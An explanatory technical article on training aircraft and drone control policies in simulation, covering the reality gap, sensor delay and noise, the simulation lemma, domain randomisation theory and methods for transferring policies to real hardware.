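# How simulation training and sensor data limit the reliability of AI that controls aircraft and vehicles

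## What does it mean to train a control system in simulation?

To train a control system in simulation, developers write a computer model of an aircraft or vehicle and its surroundings, let a control program operate the model many times, and adjust the program according to how well it does. They then load the finished program onto the real machine. Most such programs are neural networks, and the rule a network learns for turning observations into control commands is called a policy. Developers usually adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a numerical score, called the reward, instead of examples of correct behaviour.

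The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists racing drones that beat human champions among the field's successes. Training in simulation also has two persistent weaknesses. A simulator only approximates physics, so a policy can learn to depend on something that isn't true of the real machine. The policy also relies on sensor readings, which may be late, wrong or missing, or may leave out something important.

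### One training run

*FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for fixed-wing aircraft flying near the ground. In one of its tasks, the policy's only job is to keep a small aircraft at a set altitude. Each attempt, or episode, starts with the simulated aircraft 12 to 18 metres above or below that altitude.

The simulator first produces a state, which consists of the aircraft's true height, speed, attitude and rotation, and the positions of its elevator and throttle. A sensor model then turns the state into readings. It can add random noise or a constant offset, round the values, hold the last value between samples, or delay each reading by a fixed time. The policy receives eleven numbers, including the height error, vertical speed and pitch angle, and outputs an elevator command and a throttle command. The simulator passes these commands through a model of the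 servo and motor, which respond with a lag. It then calculates the forces on the aircraft and advances the state by 10 milliseconds. The cycle repeats until the aircraft hits the ground, stalls or reaches the time limit.

Every step also yields a reward. In the altitude task, the reward is largest when the height error is zero and decreases along a bell curve as the error grows. The formula subtracts points for wrong airspeed, rapid pitching, jerky commands and overshooting the target, and adds a bonus for each step the aircraft survives. A learning algorithm then uses the accumulated rewards, rather than a set of correct elevator angles, to adjust the network's parameters so that commands that led to higher totals become more likely.

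El Hariry and colleagues ran 150 million steps of altitude training in under five minutes, using proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. At 10 milliseconds a step, that is about 17 days of flying. The resulting policies came within a metre of the target altitude and held it in all 200 test episodes on each of two aircraft models. However, they had perfect information, because the simulator by default bypasses the sensor model and gives the policy the aircraft's true state.

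### Why developers use simulators, and what a test in one can show

An untrained network issues more or less arbitrary commands, and a real aircraft would not survive many of them. In a simulator, a crash uses only a fraction of a second of computing. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) gives two reasons for keeping most learning inside simulators: real-world data are scarce, and the consequences of bad actions are unbearable. Simulation is also fast, and the FALCON-S simulator can run 16,384 copies of an aircraft at once on one graphics card. Developers can also replay a rare event exactly, with the same gust at the same instant, which they cannot do outdoors.

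Not every policy needs that much training. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained a controller to hold commanded roll and pitch angles with as little as three minutes of simulated flight, not counting a short initial set of random commands. They then flew it on a real 3.8-kilogram aircraft in Norway. They still had good reason not to start training in the air, because their early policies oscillated so badly in flight that they had to halve the commands to keep the aircraft up.

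Training a policy in simulation differs from testing it there because the simulator's output changes the policy during training, whereas developers freeze the policy before they test it. Bøhn and colleagues trained in a simulator and tested in the air. The same group's earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), did both in simulation and left open how well its policies would transfer to real flight. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), which studies small four-rotor drones in gusty air, also contains no flight tests and describes its conclusions about real deployment as inferential.

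Testing a policy in the simulator it trained in can miss flaws caused by the simulator's own errors. If the simulator overstates how strongly the air damps a pitching motion, the policy learns to rely on that damping, and the test won't expose the problem because it includes the same excess damping. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well by exploiting such errors. Bøhn and colleagues partly addressed this by flying a policy in a simulator whose parameters differed from those used in training. This method can measure the policy's sensitivity only to the parameters that the testers choose to vary.

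### The decision process in symbols

Researchers usually describe the control problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the command. "Partially observable" means the policy receives readings rather than the state itself. Aljalbout and colleagues write the process as $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{O}, \gamma)$.

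| Symbol | Meaning | In the altitude task |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | possible states $s$ | true height, speed, attitude and so on |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | possible commands $a$ | elevator and throttle settings |
| $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | dynamics: how the state changes after a command | the physics of the aircraft and the air |
| $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$ | reward | high when the height error is small |
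| $\mathcal{Z}$ | possible readings $z$ | what the height sensor can report |
| $\mathcal{O}(z_t \mid s_t)$ | observation model: how the state produces readings | noise and delay in the height sensor |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | how much later rewards count |

Partial observation is a practical difficulty even in so simple a task. Suppose the height sensor reports half a second late and the current reading is 49 metres. The aircraft may be flying level at 49 metres. It may also be climbing at 2 metres per second and already be at 50, or sinking at the same rate and be at 48. Each case calls for a different elevator command, and the single reading fits all of them. (To fit a delayed sensor into the notation, the modeller counts readings still in transit as part of the state.)

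The policy therefore needs some record of the past. In the formal scheme it acts on a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that past readings and commands imply. The goal is the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathcal{R}(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right]$$

Real systems approximate the belief. Bøhn and colleagues fed their network a short history of recent measurements. Many other aircraft run a filter that computes a state estimate, a best guess of position, speed and attitude from noisy readings over time. If the sensors deliver the full state without noise, as in the default FALCON-S setting, the controller doesn't need a belief and the problem is considerably easier.

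### The reality gap and the performance gap

A simulator has its own dynamics and its own observation model, and both differ from the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated process $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real process $\mathcal{M}_r$ the reality gap. They define its two main parts, dynamics and perception, as averages:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[ D\big(\mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

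$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[ D\big(\mathcal{O}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \mathcal{O}_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is some measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The dynamics part measures the difference between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, given the same current state and command. The perception part measures the difference between the simulated and real distributions of sensor readings, given the same state. Both parts are averages over situations that arise in the real environment, so even large errors in simulating inverted flight do not increase either part if the aircraft never flies inverted.

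The performance gap belongs to one particular policy. Let $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mathcal{M}$. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) \right|$$

Sources use the term "reality gap" differently. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023), for instance, uses it for the loss of performance itself. It is useful to distinguish that loss from the mismatch between the simulator and the real world, because either can change without the other. A policy that tolerates errors may lose little performance when it moves from a crude simulator to the real world, and Aljalbout and colleagues stress that successful transfer does not require an exact replica of the world, which is unachievable anyway. A small performance loss also does not prove that a policy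 is good. A policy that crashes immediately in both environments has a loss close to zero, so developers also need to know its real-world score.

### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the gap to four sources: dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

The Norwegian flights are an example of training with wrong dynamics. Bøhn and colleagues built their aircraft model largely from wind-tunnel measurements, but its predictions differed from flight recordings, most of all for the pitching moment. The aircraft also rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. The team found that the simulator overestimated the propeller's torque, or twisting force, so the policy had learned to counteract more torque than the real propeller produced. A new policy trained without propeller torque rolled the aircraft more evenly in a brief flight test.

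*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training simulator that adds random noise to every sensor channel, with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres for height. The documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, gives 1.5 metres as a typical vertical error for a standard satellite-positioning receiver, which is 150 times as much. The comparison is rough, since an autopilot blends the receiver with other sensors to produce a smoother height. But blending does not remove every slow error. A barometer at constant height drifts with the weather and its own temperature, and air flowing past the aircraft disturbs the pressure it measures. Averaging a run of readings removes most independent noise, but it does not remove drift.

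Actuation covers everything between the policy's command and the movement of the control surface. The oscillations that forced Bøhn and colleagues to halve their commands never appeared in the simulator. The team first suspected the model's pitch damping and cut it to a tenth of its value, which helped somewhat. They had estimated the delay between command and movement at 10 milliseconds. When they trained a policy with a 100-millisecond delay instead, the oscillations almost disappeared. They believe 100 milliseconds is well above the true figure, so the change probably made the simulator less accurate even though it improved the policy. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, is also meant to produce a policy that tolerates errors in the simulator.

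System design can also cause a mismatch between training and flight, and this is easy to miss. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a drone-intercepting policy on flight data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but on early flights the onboard software delivered only 10 to 20 updates a second. The team describes matching the two rates as one of the key lessons of the work.

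The four sources can be described using the terms already in the formal definitions. A slow servo changes what happens after a command, so it counts as a difference in $\mathcal{T}$, while slow telemetry changes what the policy receives, so it counts as a difference in $\mathcal{O}$. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* instead sorts techniques by state, action, transition and reward.

### Three separate sensing problems

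"Bad sensor data" can mean several things, and they need different cures. The altitude-holding aircraft can suffer from each of them.

One problem with training in simulation is that simulated sensor data can differ from real data. Suppose a policy is trained on instant height readings, but the real sensor's readings arrive half a second late. If the aircraft is climbing at 2 metres per second towards a target of 50 metres, the reading is still 49 when it reaches 50, so the policy keeps climbing. On the way back down the reading is too high, and the aircraft sinks past the target. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) treats some delay as unavoidable on real machines and notes that it can cause growing oscillations, so its simulated velocity readings arrive 30 to 50 milliseconds late.

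Delay can do far more damage than noise. El Hariry and colleagues took a policy that tracks commanded bank angles, trained on perfect readings, and degraded its inputs. On one aircraft, the typical bank error stayed at 2.0 degrees at every level of sensor noise they tried, but a delay of 80 milliseconds raised it to 20.6 degrees. On a second aircraft, shorter delays had little effect, but 80 milliseconds raised the error from 1.3 to 9.7 degrees. Noise can be harmful too. *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026) reports that a small language model controlling a simulated miniature drone failed every hovering trial once the simulator included realistic noise, drift and a short radio delay. A conventional controller passed every trial. The paper attributes the model's failures to training data with no examples of hovering under persistent noise. Both results come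 from simulation, and neither concerns a policy that holds altitude on a fixed-wing aircraft, so the effect of noise on that task remains an open question.

A sensor can also fail in mid-flight, which changes the real observation model because the height reading vanishes, freezes or jumps. A simulator that reproduces only the healthy sensor, however accurately, gives the policy no practice at handling such failures. A frozen reading can be worse than none, because a value stuck at 49 metres, below the target height, makes the policy command a climb for as long as it lasts. According to the PX4 documentation, an autopilot with a single navigation filter, the default arrangement, can switch to another sensor when data disappear, but it has no protection against a sensor whose readings are too inaccurate for the filter and control loops to compensate for.

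The remaining problem is that a working sensor may not measure what the policy needs to know. A range finder measures the distance to the ground below. If the aircraft flies up a slope at constant clearance, the reading stays the same while the altitude rises. Even if the simulated sensor matches the real one exactly, the policy cannot determine the altitude from that reading. A more accurate simulator would not help; the aircraft needs another source of information, such as a barometer. PX4's filter detects that the range finder and the accelerometers disagree and rejects the range reading. If the range finder is the active height source and the conflict lasts five seconds, the filter resets its height to the range finder's value. If other height sources are active, it marks the range finder as faulty and stops using it, even though the instrument has measured the distance to the ground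 correctly throughout.

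## What does theory say about simulator error and missing information?

If a developer knows roughly how inaccurate a simulator's dynamics are, the simulation lemma gives an upper limit on how much worse a policy could do in the real world than in the simulator. A separate limit applies when the policy lacks information it needs, even if the simulator is perfect.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, first proved that any policy earns almost the same total reward in a model as in reality if every transition probability and average reward in the model is close enough to the true one. They proved this for a program that builds a model of its surroundings from experience. The required accuracy increases with the number of states, so their version is hard to apply to an aircraft, whose height and speed vary continuously.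 Later versions measure the error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a simulator gives a 3% chance that the aircraft stalls in the next step and the true chance is 5%, the distance is at least 0.02.

Suppose a fixed policy sees the true state and earns a reward between 0 and $R$ at each step. Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, over all states and commands. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted total reward from state $s$ in reality, and $\hat V(s)$ the same quantity in the simulator.

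1. No total can exceed $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$.
2. In both worlds, the value of a state is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.
3. Subtracting one value from the other cancels the immediate reward and leaves

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathcal T}}[\hat V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T}[\hat V(s')]\Big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T}\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big]$$

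4. The large bracket contains the error from a single wrong step. At most $e$ of the probability is in the wrong place, and the most it can be worth is $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the bracket is at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining term is the error that later steps contribute. It is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two values at any state.
5. Therefore $\Delta \le \gamma e R/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, which rearranges to

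$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.001$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 9.9 on a scale whose maximum is 100, but a discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to only about the next 100 steps. That is one second in a simulator that advances 10 milliseconds at a time, as FALCON-S does. The bound gets worse quickly if the developer cares about a longer period.

| Period that counts, at 10 ms a step | Maximum score | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
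|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | about 36,000 | about 5,140 |

The last column applies a sharper formula from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They noticed that the usual proof charges for a fresh error of size $e$ at every step, even after the accumulated errors exceed the whole of the probability. They instead track how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap. At least $(1-e)^t$ of the probability remains in common after $t$ steps, which is 37% after 1,000 steps in the example. For exact rewards, their bound is

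$$\Delta \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

Nobody can improve on this formula without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case where it holds exactly. In one world, the machine stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it has a chance $e$ at each step of moving permanently into a state that gives no reward. Suppose the first world is the simulator, the second is reality, and $e$ is 0.001. The simulator then omits a fatal event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening at each step, and the policy scores 100 in simulation but 91 in reality.

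### Why an inaccurate simulator can still produce a good policy

Most simulator errors are much less harmful than a missing fatal event. Lecture slides by Jamieson, from a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, give an exact formula for the difference that the lemma only bounds:

$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat P)\,V^\pi$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the value of giving a command and then following policy $\pi$, and $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and simulated transition probabilities. The product $(P-\hat P)V^\pi$ measures how much the simulator's error changes the expected value of the next state. The inverse matrix adds up these changes over the states that the policy reaches in the simulator, with less weight on later ones.

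An error therefore has no effect if it leaves the value of the next state unchanged. Suppose the altitude-holding aircraft from the previous section drifts sideways too fast in the simulator. Its reward depends on height, so the drift doesn't matter unless it also affects how the aircraft climbs. Errors in states that the policy never reaches also have no effect. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and commands that the policy encounters in the simulator.

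An error that changes the values may not change the decision. If the simulator undervalues every command by the same amount, the best command still ranks highest. More generally, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which studies programs that choose between machine-learning experiments, proves that the choice stays the same if the best option leads the second-best by more than twice the largest error in value. For example, if climbing has a value of 60 and flying level has a value of 40, errors of up to 9 points in each value cannot reverse their order, but errors of 11 points can.

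### Why optimisation makes the problem worse

The lemma holds for every policy, including one that training has selected. But training selects for high simulator scores, so it favours policies that score higher in the simulator than they would in the real world.

Suppose 1,000 policies would all score 50 in reality, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 to each score. Most policies will score between 47 and 53 in the simulator, but the best will score about 60, then fall back to 50 on the real machine. Searching more policies would increase the expected drop, even with an equally accurate simulator.

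Reinforcement learning can do more damage than this random search, because each update moves the policy towards whatever raised the score. If a physics error makes a manoeuvre score unrealistically well, the policy learns to perform it more often, and the error then counts for more in the average. For example, policies trained in an indoor-navigation simulator learned to slide along walls, which the simulator's collision physics allowed but a real robot could not do. Checking a simulator against old flight recordings protects only partly against this, because the recordings cover the states that earlier policies visited.

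Lobel and Parr also show that the policy that performs best in an inaccurate simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by at most twice their bound. In the one-second example this is about 18 points, because the simulator may underrate the best policy by 9 points and overrate the chosen one by 9. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further mathematics cannot shrink such bounds much, and that improvement has to come from changing the objective used to fit the simulator.

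### The limit from missing information

The analysis so far assumes that the policy observes the true state. A modeller can include sensors by counting the policy's readings and memory as part of the state, so that an error in the simulated sensor adds to $e$. This works for small errors, but if a sensor works in the simulator and fails in reality, the two distributions of readings do not overlap. Then $e$ equals 1, and the lemma allows almost any result.

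A simpler argument shows what a dead sensor can cost. Suppose a drone reaches a wall with an opening on the left or on the right, equally often, and the camera that would show the opening has failed. All its other readings are the same in both cases, so the policy has the same probability $p$ of turning left in both. Its chance of choosing correctly is

$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

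Training can change $p$, but $p$ cancels out. A larger network or a perfect simulator would not help either. The limit depends on how likely each case is. If the opening is on the left nine times out of ten, a policy that always turns left chooses correctly 90% of the time.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, extended this reasoning to sensors that provide some information. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, let $R^\perp$ be the best expected reward without any sensor, and let $I$ be the mutual information between reading and state, a standard measure of how much the reading reveals. No policy can expect more than the largest $p$ for which

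$$p\ln\frac{p}{R^\perp} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-R^\perp} \le I$$

When the sensor fails completely, $I$ is zero and the limit is $R^\perp$, which is one half for the drone. If the camera identifies the correct side 90% of the time, the formula gives a limit of exactly 0.9. The limit can also be higher than any policy can achieve. For a camera that is perfect half the time and detectably out the other half, the formula gives 0.89, but the best possible policy is right only 75% of the time because it has to guess whenever the camera is out.

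A sensor's value also depends on the task. Majumdar and colleagues analysed a robot in a row of five cells, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. The robot starts in any cell except the lava. Even with a useless sensor, it can reach the goal every time by moving left once and then right twice, because the left-hand wall stops it from going too far and it stays at the goal once it arrives. This routine earns an average of 3.425 points over five steps, compared with 4.1 for a robot that always knows its position.

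### Ways around the limit

The limit of one half applies to a single decision with no other evidence. Memory helps if the sensor worked recently and the situation changes slowly. Suppose the camera saw the opening before it failed, and each second there is a 5% chance that the opening switches sides. After $k$ seconds, the remembered side is correct with probability $\tfrac12(1 + 0.9^k)$. This probability is 95% after one second, 67% after ten and 52% after thirty.

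Adding a sensor can raise the limit, but duplicate sensors don't always help. If a backup sensor identifies the correct side 80% of the time, the policy can too. Adding a second backup of the same quality, with independent errors, leaves that figure at 80%, because the policy has to guess when the two disagree. With a third, the policy can follow the majority and be right about 90% of the time. If all three fail together, for instance in fog, having three doesn't help.

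The drone can also move to learn more. If its forward range finder still works, it can turn slightly to the left and check whether the distance suddenly increases. This takes time and space, which a hovering drone usually has, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying towards the wall while it looks.

### What theory says about domain randomisation

Domain randomisation turns part of the simulator-error problem into a missing-information problem, because no sensor reading directly identifies which version of the simulator the policy is in. The policy has to infer the version from how the machine responds.

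Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, mathematically analysed training in which each episode uses a simulator drawn at random from a set. They assumed that the policy can use its whole history of states and commands, and that an ideal training algorithm finds the policy with the best average score over the set. The loss is the difference between that policy's real-world score and the best real-world score any policy could achieve. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss over $H$ steps cannot exceed $H$.

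For a set of $M$ simulators, they prove that the loss is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $D$ limits the average number of steps the machine needs to get from any state to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of $H$. The proof constructs a policy that first tries the commands that best distinguish the simulators, and then acts as if it knew which one was real. Without memory, a policy can't do this, and the guarantee disappears.

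These results describe growth rates and are of little use as numerical guarantees. With 100 simulators and $D = 100$ steps, even ignoring the logarithm and the unknown constant, the square-root bound drops below the trivial limit of $H$ only after more than ten billion steps, or over three years of flying at 10 milliseconds a step.

The assumptions are also demanding. The real world must be one of the simulators in the set, and the policy must see the true state. The machine must also be able to reach any state from any other, which rules out crashes, but an aircraft could crash while testing its controls to find out how heavy it is. Chen and colleagues show that without the assumption that any state is reachable, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate.

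Real simulators have parameters that vary continuously, so the set of possible simulators is infinite. The theory must then divide the bound by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. If ten parameters must each fall within a particular tenth of their range, only one simulator in ten billion qualifies. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object that this probability is rarely large enough to be useful in continuous problems, and that the theory leaves out noisy or partial sensing.

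Hu and colleagues address both objections by analysing a different method, robust adversarial training, which minimises the worst loss across the set of simulators instead of the average loss. Their guarantee holds even when sensor readings are noisy and incomplete, and the loss again grows with the square root of the task's length, but it covers only linear systems that settle without control. A drone pushed sideways by a gust does not drift back by itself, so a model that includes its position fails this condition. The guarantee also still requires the real system to be in the set, so it does not apply if a sensor fails in a way that no simulator in the set reproduces.

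Developers can also use real data to decide what to randomise. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) fit a distribution of simulator parameters to recordings from the real machine and prove that, with enough data, it converges to the true parameters. The proof again assumes that some setting of the simulator's parameters matches the real machine, which is false if the simulator omits a physical effect. It also assumes that the recordings are varied enough to distinguish that setting from others.

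The strongest results concern linear quadratic control, in which the dynamics are linear and the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a well-chosen randomisation, the controller's performance approaches the optimum at the best possible rate as data accumulate. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise a system whose parameters are only roughly known. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) replaces the ideal training algorithm with a practical one that keeps the system stable at every update, but leaves nonlinear systems to future work. Aircraft behave almost linearly near steady flight, but not in a stall.

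When direct transfer fails, a simulator may still be useful for learning how to explore. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, for one mathematically simple class of problems, exploratory policies trained in simulation can exponentially reduce the real-world data needed. This approach requires a machine that can explore safely.

A policy can also meet a safety limit on average across simulators and still be unsafe in reality. Suppose it never crashes in nine simulators and crashes in 5% of flights in a tenth. Its average crash rate is 0.5%, which satisfies a limit of 1%, but if the tenth simulator is the accurate one, the real rate is five times the limit. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues add a penalty wherever the randomised simulators disagree about the next state, so that the policy avoids situations where its training is least reliable. They prove that the policy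 meets the safety limit in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the harm the simulator's error could do. However, they estimate the penalty from simulated data alone, so it doesn't account for mistakes that all the simulators share.

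## Which training methods help a policy work on real hardware?

Developers can make the simulator more accurate, or they can train a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues call the first approach reducing the reality gap and the second overcoming it, and recommend using both. Developers correct what they can measure and vary the rest during training. They then test the policy on the real machine, adjust the simulator and train again.

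| Method | Purpose | Recordings from the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| System identification | more accurate simulator | required |
| Learned residual model | more accurate simulator | required |
| Domain randomisation | tolerant policy | optional, but useful for setting the ranges |
| Simulated noise and delay | both | needed to measure the delays |
| Teacher-student training | policy that can work from sensor readings alone | not required |
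| Adaptation during operation | policy that adjusts to the machine it controls | only the latest readings in flight |
| Further training on real data | policy fitted to the real machine | required |

Two papers on four-rotor drones use several of these methods. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone to fly through gates upside down. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained one to tilt sharply and pass through a slanted slot with 5 centimetres to spare on each side.

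### Making the simulator more accurate

System identification estimates a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real machine. Developers fly the machine with varied commands and record its motion. They then replay the same commands in the simulator and calculate the average squared difference between the simulated and recorded states:

$$E(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

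Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, such as mass, drag and motor delay. An optimisation program searches for the values that minimise $E$, and the developers check the result on recordings they did not use for the fit.

Developers can also measure one component at a time. The policy of Wu and colleagues requests a thrust, but the drone's flight controller accepts a throttle setting $u$ between 0 and 1, and the thrust at a given setting depends on the battery voltage $V$. The team attached increasing weights to the drone and let it hover from a full battery to an empty one. A hovering drone's thrust equals its weight, so every reading of throttle and voltage came with a known thrust $F$. The team fitted three constants to these readings,

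$$F = \lambda_1 V^{\lambda_2}\left(\lambda_3 u^2 + (1-\lambda_3)\,u\right)$$

and used the formula to convert the policy's commands in flight.

System identification cannot estimate physical properties that the recordings do not determine. For example, if a drone only climbs and descends while being recorded, a heavy drone with strong motors produces the same recording as a light one with weak motors. System identification also cannot add a physical effect that the simulator leaves out.

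A learned residual model can supply some of the missing physics. Developers start the simulator from a recorded state, apply the recorded command and compare the predicted next state with the one that actually followed. A neural network $r_\phi$ learns to predict the difference, and the simulator adds its output at every step:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + r_\phi(s_t, a_t)$$

Aljalbout and colleagues describe several ways to correct for differences between a simulator and real hardware. Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a network to predict the forces and torques that a propeller model missed in high-speed flight. The Swift racing drone, covered in a later section, also relied on residual models like this one. Christiano and colleagues left the simulator unchanged and trained a network to convert each command into one that makes the real robot move as the simulator predicted.

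A residual model is reliable only in conditions similar to those in its recordings. If the recorded flights never exceeded 5 metres per second, the model's predictions at 15 are extrapolations, and training may push the policy towards those speeds if those predictions raise its score. Developers can reduce this risk by flying the new policy, recording the flights and fitting the model again.

Researchers can also choose inputs that are easier to simulate. Wu and colleagues gave their policy a black-and-white mask of the gap it had to fly through instead of a photograph, so the simulator had to draw only a shape, without lighting or texture. The policy therefore depends on the software that extracts the mask. Most flights used glowing frames, which a simple colour threshold found easily. With an unlit frame and unfamiliar backgrounds, a small neural network produced masks with ragged edges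 and false patches. The policy still succeeded in most flights that started 2 to 4 metres from the gap, but failed more often from farther away.

### Domain randomisation

Under domain randomisation, a policy that relies on one exact parameter value does badly in most episodes, so training favours behaviour that works across the chosen range.

Han and colleagues varied each drag coefficient within ±50% of its estimated value. They also varied the drone's response to commands within ±20%, so a command for 10 metres per second squared of thrust could produce anything from 8 to 12.

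| Quantity varied | Han and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Air drag | ±50% | 50% |
| Response to commands | ±20% | random factor, held for 30 to 90 commands |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 4 to 36 ms, plus smoothing over 80 ms | measured delay, varied by 40% for thrust and 30% for rotation |
| Random pushes | none described | up to 2 m/s² for a third of a second |

Han and colleagues' drone flew through four gates in succession, upside down part of the time, without any training on real data. It also passed repeatedly through a gate moving at about 1 metre per second. A motion-capture system with cameras around the room supplied the positions of the drone and the gates, so the flights did not test onboard sensing. The team also did not fly a policy trained without randomisation, so the flights show that the whole method can work, but not how much the randomisation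 contributed.

Wu and colleagues use random pushes to represent forces that the simulator omits. When the simulated drone is more than 1.5 metres from the gap and rotating slowly, each control step has a 10% chance of starting a push that lasts 20 steps. The drone is therefore being pushed for about two-thirds of that part of the flight. By the time it ends, a push of 2 metres per second squared has changed the drone's speed by 0.67 metres per second and moved it 11 centimetres, more than twice the clearance in the gap.

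### Delay, and errors that last

A real drone takes time to carry out a command. Han and colleagues' simulator imitates this delay by applying the average of the commands from an 80-millisecond window that ended 4 to 36 milliseconds earlier. The simulated drone therefore responds to commands that are, on average, 44 to 76 milliseconds old. Wu and colleagues fitted a similar delay and averaging window to recordings of their own drone. They also measured how long the camera and the neural network took and added both delays to their simulator.

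Sensor noise is harder to reproduce. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators add Gaussian noise of a fixed size, whereas real errors often persist over time and depend on movement, temperature, lighting and the surfaces in view. If the simulator also draws the noise afresh for each reading, the policy can learn that averaging removes it. Suppose $n$ readings each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average has standard deviation

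$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If 100 height readings each have a typical error of 1 metre and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.1 metres. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, as might happen when a barometer drifts slowly, the average has a typical error of 0.95 metres. A policy trained on independent noise would treat the average as nearly ten times as accurate as it is.

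Measurements taken at the same moment can also share errors. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that adds an independent error of up to 10 pixels to each coordinate of each gap corner during training. Averaging the four corners to locate the gap's centre halves the typical error. But a slightly bent camera mount shifts all four corners in much the same direction, so averaging does not reduce that error.

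Missing readings often come in clusters. If a camera delivers 60 images a second and loses 10% of them independently, ten lost images in a row will occur about once every six years on average. If the same 10% is lost in half-second blocks, 30 images in a row will be lost about every five seconds. A simulator that drops images independently can therefore match the real loss rate and still give a policy almost no practice at flying through a real interruption. A later section covers training with whole sensors removed.

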